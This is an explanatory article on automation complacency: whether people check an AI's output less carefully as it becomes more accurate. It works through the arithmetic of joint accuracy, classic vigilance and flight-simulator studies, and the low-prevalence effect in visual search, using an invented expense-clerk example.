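# Do people check AI less carefully as it becomes more accurate?

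## What does it mean to say that users relax as an AI gets better?

Many organisations let an AI make a first judgement and have a person check it for mistakes before anyone acts on it. An old worry is that people check less carefully as the machine gets better, because someone who hardly ever finds a mistake stops looking for one. Engineers and psychologists first raised this worry about process plants and cockpits, and researchers have since tested it on people who use AI advice, including professional recruiters. If the worry is right, less careful checking cancels part of the gain from a better AI, and in the extreme case it could make an organisation's decisions worse than before.

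Suppose a clerk approves travel-expense claims. An AI reads each claim with its receipts and marks it "pay" or "refuse". The clerk sees the claim, the receipts and the mark, and either confirms the mark or reverses it. A thousand claims come in each month. Every claim has a correct mark under the company's rules, but nobody tells the clerk afterwards what it was.

The AI's *accuracy* is the share of claims it would mark correctly on its own (writers on automation usually call this *reliability*). Suppose it is 75%, so that 750 marks are right and 250 are wrong. The *catch rate* is the share of those 250 errors that the clerk notices and corrects. The *wrongful override rate* is the share of the 750 correct marks that she reverses. *Joint accuracy* is the share of the thousand final decisions that are right. *Reliance* is how often she goes along with the AI, whether or not it is right.

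Other terms describe her attention. *Vigilance* is sustained attention to a stream of cases to notice the occasional error. *Automation complacency* means monitoring the system less than its failures warrant, so that she misses failures or notices them late. *Automation bias* means accepting the AI's mark instead of examining the receipts herself. Complacency and bias often occur together, but a clerk who opens every receipt and still bases her judgment on the mark shows bias without much complacency. The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It could lower her catch rate even if she tried as hard as ever.

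### Less effort, fewer catches, worse decisions

"The clerk relaxes as the AI gets better" can mean that she puts less effort into checking, that she catches a smaller share of the AI's errors, or that the company ends up with more wrong decisions. Less effort doesn't necessarily mean she catches a smaller share of errors, and catching a smaller share doesn't necessarily lead to more wrong decisions, though people tend to assume both.

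Relaxing can mean putting in less effort, which a researcher can measure by timing the clerk, counting the receipts she opens or tracking her eyes. Suppose she has learned that the AI misreads receipts in foreign currencies and gets nearly everything else right. She can then skim the domestic claims, finish in half the time and still catch just as many errors as before.

Researchers disagree about whether to call her complacent. Definitions of complacency vary, but Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find that they mostly share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some proper standard requires, and performs worse as a result. Some researchers go further and say that complacency can be inferred only when an error has occurred. Merritt and colleagues object that this is somewhat circular, since it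 makes a supposed result of complacency part of its definition. The alternative is to compare how often people check with how often they should, in which case checking less is not in itself a fault. When the AI's accuracy rises from 75% to 95%, the number of errors in a thousand claims drops from 250 to 50, so an average check has a fifth as many errors to find. If the clerk has other work waiting, she has good reason to move some of her time to it, and Merritt and colleagues note that such a shift of attention may well be rational when the system is highly reliable. The right amount of checking is hard to determine, and depends on the consequences of a missed error and what else she could be doing.

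The catch rate can also fall when people put in the same effort, because a better AI has usually eliminated the easy-to-spot errors first. If the old version overlooked missing receipts and the new one only gets obscure clauses of the travel policy wrong, the clerk will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors even if she checks just as carefully. A fair test of relaxation therefore has to show people the same errors, or equally hard ones, from a more accurate and a less accurate AI. Comparing catch rates before and after an upgrade isn't enough, because the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

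### The arithmetic of joint accuracy

The step from catch rate to final decisions takes a little arithmetic. Call the AI's accuracy *a*, the wrongful override rate *f* and the catch rate *c*. In a share *a* of cases the AI is right, and the clerk leaves a fraction 1 − *f* of these alone. In the remaining share, 1 − *a*, the AI is wrong, and she corrects a fraction *c*. Adding the two gives

joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

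The formula works for decisions with two options, where reversing a wrong mark always gives the right one. With more than two options, the clerk might spot an error but replace it with another, so *c* should include only the errors she corrects. The formula also gives all mistakes equal weight, which a company that minds fraud more than late reimbursement would want to change.

Three made-up cases show what this formula implies. In the first, the AI is right 75% of the time and the clerk is alert, so the final accuracy is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.9125, or 91.3%. In the second, the AI is right 95% of the time and she checks less carefully, so the final accuracy is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.9505, or 95.1%. In the third, the AI is right 90% of the time and she approves everything, so the final accuracy is also 90%.

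| AI accuracy | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | AI errors missed per 1,000 claims | Right marks spoiled per 1,000 claims | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 5% | 50 | 37.5 | 91.3% |
| 95% | 20% | 1% | 40 | 9.5 | 95.1% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 90.0% |

Between the first two rows, the catch rate falls from 80% to 20%, yet the company makes fewer wrong decisions. It also lets fewer of the AI's errors through, 40 instead of 50, because the better AI makes so few. A headline saying that users of the better AI "miss four errors out of five" would be true, but a manager who went back to the old AI because of it would be making a mistake.

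In the third row, the final results are less accurate with the better AI than with the mediocre one, by a little over one percentage point. But this happens only if the clerk has almost stopped checking. If she caught one in eight of the 90% AI's errors and spoiled no correct marks, the two arrangements would tie, and if she caught more, the better AI would win. Once an AI's own accuracy passes 91.3%, it beats the first arrangement even if nobody checks its output, so it could lose only if the clerk spoiled more marks than she corrected. The worry about final results is therefore strongest when the AI has improved only modestly and checking has almost stopped.

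Something like the second row appears in real data, though with the AI's accuracy held constant. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people assess the prices of used cars with an AI that was right 75% of the time. When the AI's advice came with written explanations, people followed it more often whether it was right or wrong, so they caught fewer of its errors. Their decisions still became more accurate. This is expected from the formula, because at 75% accuracy an equal rise in agreement with right and wrong advice gains three right decisions for every one it loses.

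That is a real gain in accuracy, but nobody got better at telling good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can distinguish the AI's correct recommendations from its incorrect ones. By this definition, users who accept everything from a highly accurate system are only complying, even if they perform very well.

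For the same reason, we can tell little about results from reliance alone. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the AI is right in two cases out of three and people follow it in two cases out of three. Say there are 300 cases, so the AI gets 100 wrong and people overrule it 100 times. If they overrule exactly the 100 errors, joint accuracy is 100%. If they overrule 100 of the 200 correct recommendations, joint accuracy is 33.3%, even though they relied on the AI equally often. So a study that reports only that people followed the more accurate AI more often has not yet shown that anything went wrong, since it is sensible to follow a more accurate AI more often.

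### Three baselines

To find out whether relaxing did any harm, a researcher needs to know how often the person is right alone, how often the AI is right alone, and how often the two are right when they work together. Studies often leave one of these out.

Comparing the joint accuracy with the AI's accuracy alone shows what the person adds. Subtracting *a* from the formula leaves (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*, the errors she corrects minus the right marks she spoils. In the 95% case, the clerk corrects 10 errors and spoils 9.5 right marks per thousand claims, a net gain of half a claim a month. Someone who saw only the joint accuracy of 95.1% would not know how little she adds. This AI makes nineteen right marks for every wrong one, so her checking helps only if her catch rate is more than nineteen times her wrongful override rate. With the 75% AI, it has to be more than three times.

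We need the person-alone figure to tell whether looking harder would have helped. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) models a user who, in each case, either accepts the AI's recommendation or ignores it and solves the task herself, so the team is as accurate as the AI on the cases she accepts and as accurate as she is on the rest. Suppose the clerk solves a randomly chosen share *s* of the claims and is right with probability *h* whatever the AI said. Joint accuracy is then (1 − *s*)*a* + *sh*, a weighted average of the AI's accuracy *a* and her own. If she is right 85% of the time, reworking more claims will on average improve the results with a 75% AI and worsen them with a 95% AI, so the company benefits if she relaxes with the more accurate one. The team can be more accurate than both her and the AI only if she picks the right claims to rework, and simply trying harder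 on all of them doesn't achieve that.

When the clerk confirms a wrong mark, the AI may have misled her, or she might have got that claim wrong anyway. To tell which, some experiments ask for an answer before the advice appears and again after it. *Over-reliance* in the strict sense then means switching from a right first answer to the AI's wrong one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that this method works only when the first answer and the advice differ. If they agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on her own judgement.

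The expense clerk never gives a first answer, because the mark is on the screen when she opens the claim, and most real checking works the same way. A control group that works without the AI can supply the missing comparison. For each case, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) takes the share of the control group who disagree with the AI, then measures how far the answers of people who received the advice have moved towards it. If 40% of unaided clerks would have disagreed with a certain mark and only 10% of aided clerks do, the advice changed the answers of three quarters of those who would otherwise have disagreed. Calculating this separately for right and wrong marks shows whether people follow good advice more readily than bad.

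*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) has all three baselines. A default judgment is a court's ruling against someone who never responded to the lawsuit. Reviewers with AI help generally did better than unaided reviewers and better than the AI alone, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes. The study counted a case as over-reliance only when assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation on a requirement that unassisted reviewers had judged correctly. This happened in some cases, but the gains from following correct recommendations outweighed the losses. The result is better than usual, since Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

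### Where the worry comes from

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its radar operators were missing German submarines, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth, who published his results in 1948, built a laboratory version of the job. People watched a pointer that moved one step every second and reported when it skipped a step, which happened twelve times in twenty minutes. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a later chapter, detections fell by about 10% after half an hour, then fell more slowly for the rest of a two-hour watch. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that a half-hour break restored performance completely. Mackworth showed that people get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch. But his observers had no machine judging the cases for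 them, so he did not show that people watch a good machine less closely than a poor one.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short article about control rooms and flight decks, makes that further claim. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, and much of that is monitoring. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, which is a stronger claim than a 10% drop supports. She added that operators will not watch automatic controls properly if the controls have worked acceptably for a long time. Companies install these controls because they do the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that they are doing it well. Her "final irony" was that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment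 in operator training. She based her argument on earlier research and her knowledge of industrial plants, not on an experiment that varied how often the automation failed.

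## Do people monitoring a machine miss more of its failures when it fails less often?

People generally miss a larger share of a machine's failures when it fails less often, at least when they have other work to do at the same time. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) varied the reliability of an automated monitor and measured how well people noticed its failures. Other researchers have since extended the work, mostly with simulated flying tasks. The 1993 paper is usually cited for the general finding, but its main result was about something slightly different.

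### Steady and changing reliability

Forty people took part in the two 1993 experiments, in four half-hour sessions. In the full simulation, they had three jobs: keeping a moving marker on target by hand, managing the aircraft's fuel, and watching its systems for malfunctions. A computer routine handled the third job but failed to detect some malfunctions, and participants had to notice those and step in.

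Parasuraman and colleagues defined the routine's reliability as the percentage of malfunctions it detected. This is narrower than the expense AI's accuracy because it leaves out the times when the routine correctly does nothing. Suppose one instrument reading in a hundred shows a malfunction, and the routine detects half of the malfunctions and never raises a false alarm. Its reliability is 50%, but it judges 99.5% of the readings correctly. A "low-reliability" routine in these experiments is therefore very different from an AI that gets half its cases wrong. The catch rate, which is the share of the malfunctions missed by the routine that the participant noticed, is easier to apply to people checking AI.

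For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant, at either a low or a high level. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes with the automation, participants in the constant group were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those in the switching group. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the constant reliability had made them complacent.

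This result doesn't show that people miss more failures when the routine is more reliable. Some people in the steady group had a good routine and others had a poor one, and the alternating routine's average reliability was between the two. If only the number of failures mattered, people with the alternating routine should have done about as well as the steady group as a whole. They did much better, so the changes themselves probably helped. Perhaps people remembered after a bad ten minutes that the routine could fail, and kept checking through the good ten minutes that followed. Testing whether higher reliability lowers the catch rate requires comparing different levels directly, as later experiments did.

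Parasuraman and colleagues also had people monitor the routine with no other task. These people detected failures very efficiently, and variations in the routine's reliability made no difference. So people could see the failures, and a reliable routine alone didn't make them stop looking.

The malfunctions were not especially hard to spot either. People who did the monitoring by hand detected over 70% of them, according to a review by Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. The rate fell substantially when people left the monitoring to the automation and had the other two tasks to do.

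### Better machines, more misses

May, Molloy and Parasuraman, also in 1993, varied how reliable the automation was. People noticed more of its failures when it was less reliable, but even at low levels of reliability they did worse than they would have done by monitoring manually. This suggests that giving people a less reliable machine would not keep them fully alert.

Simulations like these also allow a fairer test than a real upgrade. The experimenters choose which malfunctions the routine misses, so they can make its failures equally easy to see at every level of reliability.

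Singh, Tiwari and Singh ran a larger experiment of the same kind, in which 120 people who were not pilots used a flight simulator whose automation had low, moderate or high reliability. All had practised for ten minutes without the automation and trained with it for either half an hour or an hour. High, unchanging reliability increased complacency, and participants in that condition also found the work less demanding as the sessions went on. However, Singh and colleagues define complacency as the inability to detect a malfunction of the automation, which is close to the usage that Merritt and colleagues call circular. The result is therefore best read as showing only that people caught fewer of the failures.

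Still, a routine that misses several malfunctions in half an hour fails far more often than the equipment that worried Bainbridge. Gouraud and colleagues mention operators who work with systems that fail once in ten million hours. A pilot who flew a thousand hours a year with such a system would see it fail once every ten thousand years, on average. No laboratory can reproduce that failure rate, and the closest an experiment can come is to have the automation fail only once.

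In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman had people monitor a system that failed only once. People were less likely to notice the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early. Each person either notices the failure or misses it, so the catch rate in such a study is the share of people who noticed, and measuring it well takes many participants. But the design matches real work, where people normally haven't just seen the machine fail.

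Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies in which participants flew by hand while monitoring several aircraft displays for failures. The automation itself failed only once over three sessions. As reliability rose, participants trusted the system more and monitored it less well, and realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring. They also did worse as they gained experience with the system and when the displays were mentally harder to monitor.

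The effect of experience matters most for real work, because a laboratory participant has used the machine for a few hours and an employee may have used it for years. If people keep getting worse over months, short experiments understate the problem. Three sessions are too few to show whether this happens, since the decline might level off on the second day.

In Bailey and Scerbo's studies, trust rose and monitoring declined as reliability increased. These results are consistent with reliability building trust and trust reducing checking, but they don't prove it. A more reliable machine also fails less often, so the prevalence effect could produce the same decline in monitoring without any change in trust.

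Some evidence also suggests that the pattern can appear without anyone holding a mistaken opinion of the machine. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) simulates an operator with a connectionist network, a set of simple units that learns by strengthening and weakening the links between them. The model accounts for the basic complacency effect, the difference between steady and changing reliability, and the effect of task complexity. It also accounts for the benefit of occasionally handing the task back to the operator, which Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had found in people in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. If a network this simple can reproduce these results, people may just be learning that they seldom need to respond while the automation is on. That would make it harder to fix the problem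 by telling them that the machine is fallible, since most of them already know that.

### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) give the best-known explanation of why a second task matters so much in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experiments up to then. They argue that complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Someone who neglects the marker sees it drift off target within seconds, but neglecting the automated gauges usually has no visible effect, because the automated routine has dealt with the malfunction. Checking the gauges takes attention from the manual task and usually turns up nothing, so people gradually shift their attention to the manual task, where it makes a difference.

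This would account for most of the results so far. People with no other task have nothing else useful to attend to, so they keep watching the routine however reliable it is. When they have other tasks, they have less reason to look back at a more reliable routine. Experience makes their monitoring worse because they have had more time to learn that looking is a waste. If the routine turns bad every ten minutes, they keep having reasons to look back at it.

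Measurements of eye movements support the account. Gouraud and colleagues cite several studies in which operators looked at the raw information less often when they used automation than when they controlled the system themselves. They also describe the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 in clear weather. Investigators concluded that the crew was preoccupied with a red light in the cockpit and didn't notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly losing height. The accident doesn't show whether the crew would have watched a less reliable autopilot more closely.

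Parasuraman and Manzey also report that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. This is what one would expect if people are moving their attention to where it is most useful, since practice makes them better at that. Parasuraman and Manzey see automation bias as a related effect that also depends on attention. An expense clerk with a queue of phone calls is thus in much the same position as the simulated pilot. If she has nothing else to do, this account predicts much less complacency.

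But competition from other tasks can't be the only cause, because Mackworth's observers got worse even though they had only a pointer to watch. When people have no other task, their attention may drift to their own thoughts. In a 2017 review, Gouraud and colleagues suggested that trusting a reliable system frees up mental effort, which people then use for mind wandering, or thinking about things unrelated to the job. They acknowledged that mind wandering might instead come first and make people complacent.

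A year later they tested part of this idea in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018). They asked 16 volunteers from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory where two of the three researchers worked, to supervise an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles. Each volunteer did this on two days, and the autopilot met 67 clusters of obstacles each day. It turned the wrong way 27 times (40%) on one day and 5 times (7%) on the other. When an orange circle warned of a coming collision, the volunteer had to press a button to make the drone descend. About every two minutes, volunteers also answered a question on a second screen about where their attention had been.

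The volunteers trusted the unreliable autopilot less and found it more demanding to supervise, but their minds wandered about as often on both days. If reliability had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one in thoughts unrelated to the task about half the time. Volunteers reported such thoughts more often as time went on, in 30% of their answers in the first ten minutes and 47% in the last ten. When their minds wandered, they rated the task as less demanding and their pupils were smaller, which Gouraud and colleagues interpret as lower engagement.

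With 16 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability. The volunteers' only other task was answering the questions, so the setting resembles the 1993 single-task condition, where reliability made no difference either. They also had to acknowledge every avoidance manoeuvre with two button presses, which brought them back to the screen on both days.

How often volunteers' minds wandered also doesn't show how many errors they caught. With only five errors on the reliable day, a single miss would change a volunteer's catch rate by 20 percentage points, so a comparison of catch rates would have been very rough. The study is evidence against one explanation of why reliability might matter, that people's minds wander more when a machine is reliable. It doesn't contradict the experiments in which people with other work to do missed more failures of the more reliable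 machine.

Gouraud and colleagues also describe a simulator study by Casner and Schooler, in which pilots flew airline-style approaches to landing with varying amounts of work left to them. At higher levels of automation, when the pilots had no interaction with the system, they were more likely to think about unrelated things instead of planning the flight ahead. So mind wandering may depend on how much of the work is automated, even if it doesn't depend on how well the machine performs.

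### Handing over more of the work

Researchers use *degree of automation* to mean how much of the work a machine does. This is separate from how often the machine fails, though people discussing complacency often confuse the two. For example, an expense AI could highlight the relevant parts of a receipt, recommend "pay" or "refuse", or pay the claim itself unless the clerk stopped it within an hour. Each version is more automated than the one before, but all three could be equally accurate.

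*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As the machine did more of the work, people and machine together performed better in routine operation, and people had less work to do. But people also coped worse when the automation failed, and understood less of what was going on. Researchers call this trade-off the "lumberjack" effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely when the machine went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action, which the expense AI already does when it recommends "pay" or "refuse".

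Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether this happens outside the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they did not find the trade-off among licensed nuclear operators who worked with different degrees of automation in a full-scale simulator of a plant's control room. Wickens and colleagues replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effects but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). They accepted that the experiment had found no effect, but denied that it had properly tested the trade-off.

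The test is hard to arrange because the experimenter has to let the automation fail while people depend on it, then compare how well they recover at each degree of automation. Licensed crews are scarce and realistic scenarios are long, so a control-room study will have few such failures to compare, and a real effect could go undetected. But Jamieson and Skraaning may be right, because a control room has many displays, and an operator who overlooks a failure on one may see its consequences on another. People in the flight simulations had fewer chances to notice a failure they had first missed.

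Neither the meta-analysis nor the nuclear study compared a machine that fails often with one that seldom fails. The meta-analysis is therefore only indirect evidence that people catch a smaller share of a machine's failures when it is more reliable, and the nuclear study is only indirect evidence against this. But the nuclear study is a reason to be cautious about experiments on people who learned to use a simulated cockpit that same day. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that experts become complacent too is some reassurance about those experiments, although experts may behave differently in a simplified task than at work.

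### How often should anyone look?

Whether the people who missed failures did anything wrong depends, as with the expense clerk, on how often they should have looked. Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that we can't tell from the misses alone, because someone with several things to watch will sometimes miss something even if they divide their attention perfectly. Moray and Inagaki would call people complacent only if they looked less often than the best plan required.

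In this invented example, an operator flies by hand while also watching an automated gauge. When the automation fails, the gauge shows it for one minute and then returns to normal. The operator loses one point on the flying task each time she looks at the gauge, and 20 points for each failure she misses. She catches every failure if she looks every minute, and a quarter of them on average if she looks every four minutes. The table gives the points she can expect to lose in an hour.

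| How often she looks | Points lost with 12 failures an hour | Points lost with 2 failures an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every minute | 60 | 60 |
| Every four minutes | 195 | 45 |
| Never | 240 | 40 |

She should look every minute if the machine fails more than three times an hour and never look if it fails less often, because at three failures an hour the penalty for sixty looks equals the penalty for three misses. Her catch rate is therefore 100% with 12 failures an hour and 0% with 2. An experimenter who recorded only the catch rates would report that monitoring collapsed completely under reliable automation, although she did as well as anyone could in both cases.

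The same example shows that higher reliability doesn't always justify less checking. If failures drop from 12 an hour to 4, an operator still does best by looking every minute, because she loses 60 points that way and would lose 80 by ignoring the gauge. If she began to look every four minutes, she would lose 75 points and be complacent in Moray and Inagaki's sense. So the standard can show that people are complacent as well as that they aren't, but to apply it, a researcher has to know how often people looked and what they lost with each look and each miss.

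Most of the experiments above don't meet that standard. The 1993 experiments, the single-failure study, and the studies by Singh and colleagues and by Bailey and Scerbo mainly measured whether people detected failures. The single-task condition of 1993 shows that people could detect the failures, but not that they should have spent time looking for them when they also had to fly the plane. Eye-movement data come closer because they show how often people looked. But they can't show that people looked too seldom without a measure of how much harm a missed failure does and how much time looking takes from other tasks.

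Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply the missing standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modeled a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks. The best plan in their model was the same however reliable the automation was. This need not conflict with Moray and Inagaki, since the best plan in the invented example is also the same at 12 failures an hour as at 4.

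When Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with steady, highly reliable automation fell further short of optimal monitoring than the others did. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson regard this as inconsistent with complacency, presumably because people who relax as they learn to trust a machine ought to become less efficient at monitoring it. The participants with reliable automation may instead have been slow to work out a good way of dividing their attention.

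This is hard to reconcile with Bailey and Scerbo's finding that participants got worse at monitoring as they gained experience, but the two results use different measures. People can catch fewer failures and still waste less effort overall, as the operator in the example does by no longer looking at a gauge that fails twice an hour. An experiment would have to record looks, costs and missed failures in the same people over many sessions to show which is happening.

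Moray and Inagaki's objection concerns whether the operator is to blame for the failures she misses. She still misses them, and her employer may lose more from each one than she does. If she loses 20 points per miss and the airline loses 200, then at 2 failures an hour the airline loses 400 points an hour when she ignores the gauge. It would rather give up 60 points of flying performance to have her look every minute. She is dividing her attention sensibly given her own losses, but she catches none of the failures the airline needs her to catch.

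## Does the rarity of errors by itself make them easier to miss?

Even without a machine's help, people miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. This prevalence effect may explain some of the extra misses that Bailey and Scerbo saw with reliable automation.

The best-known demonstration, *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), used a laboratory version of airport baggage screening. People looked for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent pictures of objects and said whether one was there. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In a thousand images, that comes to 35, 16 and 3 missed tools. As with the expense clerk, people missed a larger share of the tools as tools became rarer, but a smaller number of them.

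Other researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards and signs of cancer in mammograms, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In a mobile game about airport screening, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of that gap may be due to differences between the items themselves, or to players having had little practice at recognising the rarest ones.

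*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an exception, a search for lesions in which even novices missed rare targets no more often than common ones. This may be because the task was fairly easy.

### A stricter standard or a shorter search

Someone searching a bag for guns decides whether each object she looks at is a gun and, if it isn't, whether to keep looking or pass the bag. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, argue that when guns are rare, she needs more evidence before she calls something a gun and gives up the search sooner.

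Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, helps test whether people apply a stricter standard. It separates a person's *sensitivity* (d′), which is how well she can tell targets from everything else, from her *criterion*, which is how much evidence she requires before she says "target". If rarity made people worse at seeing guns, d′ would fall. If it only made them stricter, they would miss more guns but also raise fewer false alarms.

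Researchers usually find the second pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a rare target (in 1–30% of images) and a common one (in 40–60%). Rarity made the criterion stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, but did not reliably change sensitivity. The shift increased with the difference in frequency and was about as large in professionals as in novices. Its direction is hardly in doubt, but the average may be somewhat too high, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and more than half of the eligible comparisons were left out for lack of data.

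Eye tracking gives more direct evidence. In *Long-term memory and visual working memory targets exhibit distinct sensitivity and criterion*, Collins and Schmidt (2026) cite earlier findings that people can fail to recognise a rare target even while looking straight at it. Searching for longer would not have helped them, because they were already looking at the target.

The evidence that people search for less time when targets are rare comes mainly from response times. Wolfe and Van Wert made targets gradually more and less common over 1,000 images. People answered "absent" faster when targets were rarer, but the time they took to answer "present" did not change. Measures that reduce the prevalence effect seem to work partly by making people search longer before answering "absent". In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which tested planted targets, people took about 3.0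 seconds to answer "absent" with the measures in place and 2.8 seconds without them.

Giving up early can't be the only cause, however. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* that someone who continuously watches a changing display has no separate images to give up on. Neither did the people who watched gauges in the flight simulations. An expense clerk decides for herself when she has read enough of a receipt, so she could miss errors both by giving up early and through whatever causes continuous watchers to miss them.

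### Are the misses just hasty key presses?

Someone who has answered "absent" fifty times in a row may press that key again just as she notices the gun. If so, the misses in these experiments would come from habitual key presses more than from lapses of attention. Fleck and Mitroff tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) by letting half of their 20 participants press a key to reverse their previous answer.

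| Images containing a target | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With corrections allowed, the remaining differences were not statistically significant. Nearly all the corrections were of misses, so people evidently knew they had just missed a target. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that hasty responses caused most of the effect. They doubted that it explained misses in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, whereas their participants took less than three seconds per image.

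With the usual statistics, it is hard to distinguish hasty key presses from a stricter criterion for reporting a target. Applying the signal detection formula to the published averages for the group without corrections gives a d′ of about 3.7 at all three frequencies, which looks like a change of criterion. But a habit of pressing "absent" would also produce more misses and fewer false alarms.

Haste is probably only one reason people miss rare targets more often. Only ten people in that test could correct their answers, and they still missed 4% of common targets and 10% of rare ones, so the test could have failed to detect a moderate effect. In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe gave people a harder search, for guns and knives in realistic baggage images, and found a prevalence effect even when people could correct their answers. When Wolfe and Van Wert put targets in 98% of images, people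 raised more false alarms, but they were no faster to say "present" and became much slower to say "absent". If they had simply been rushing their most frequent answer, they should have said "present" faster.

Researchers can also ask people to look for two kinds of target at once, one rarer than the other. Hasty responses, early stopping and general inattention should affect both kinds. But in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people missed the rarer kind more often and took longer to respond when they did find it.

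The objection is still useful for checking AI. A clerk who clicks "confirm" hundreds of times a day may well confirm a mark just after noticing it is wrong, and an undo button would let her fix it. The button would not help with errors she looked at and judged acceptable.

### When missing most of the errors is the best policy

A stricter standard can be the right response to rarer errors. To see why, suppose we score how suspicious each of the AI's marks looks to the expense clerk. Correct marks score 0 on average and wrong marks score 2, and the scores for each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so it is 2.

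She reverses every mark that scores above some threshold *t*. She then misses a share Φ(*t* − 2) of the AI's errors and wrongly reverses a share 1 − Φ(*t*) of its correct marks, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The miss rate is one minus the catch rate, and a false alarm is a wrongful override.

The best threshold is the score at which reversing and confirming have the same expected cost. The heights of the two bell curves show that a wrong mark is e^(2*t* − 2) times as likely as a correct one to score exactly *t*. If a share *p* of the marks are wrong, there are (1 − *p*)/*p* correct marks for every wrong one. The costs balance when

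e^(2*t* − 2) = [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

and taking logarithms gives

*t* = 1 + ½ ln{[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)}

Suppose first that the two mistakes cost the same.

- When half of the marks are wrong, there is one correct mark for each wrong one. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so *t* = 1, and she misses Φ(−1), or 16% of the errors.
- When 10% are wrong, there are nine correct marks for each wrong one. The threshold rises to 1 + ½ × 2.20 = 2.10, and she misses Φ(0.10), or 54%.
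- When 1% are wrong, there are 99 correct marks for each wrong one. The threshold rises to 1 + ½ × 4.60 = 3.30, and she misses Φ(1.30), or 90%.

She misses a larger share of errors when they are rare because a slightly suspicious mark is then much more likely to be correct. Her eyesight, effort and knowledge of the travel policy are the same in all three cases.

In the last row of the table below, a miss is now 99 times as bad as a false alarm. This exactly offsets the 99 correct marks for each wrong one, so the threshold returns to 1 and she again misses only 16%.

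| Share of marks that are wrong | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Errors missed | Correct marks reversed | Wrong final decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 159 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.10 | 54% | 1.8% | 70 |
| 1% | 1 | 3.30 | 90% | 0.05% | 9.5 |
| 1% | 99 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 159 |

In the third row, she catches about one of the ten errors in a thousand claims. If she confirmed every claim without looking, there would be 10 wrong decisions instead of 9.5, so her checking barely helps, even though no one with her sensitivity could do better.

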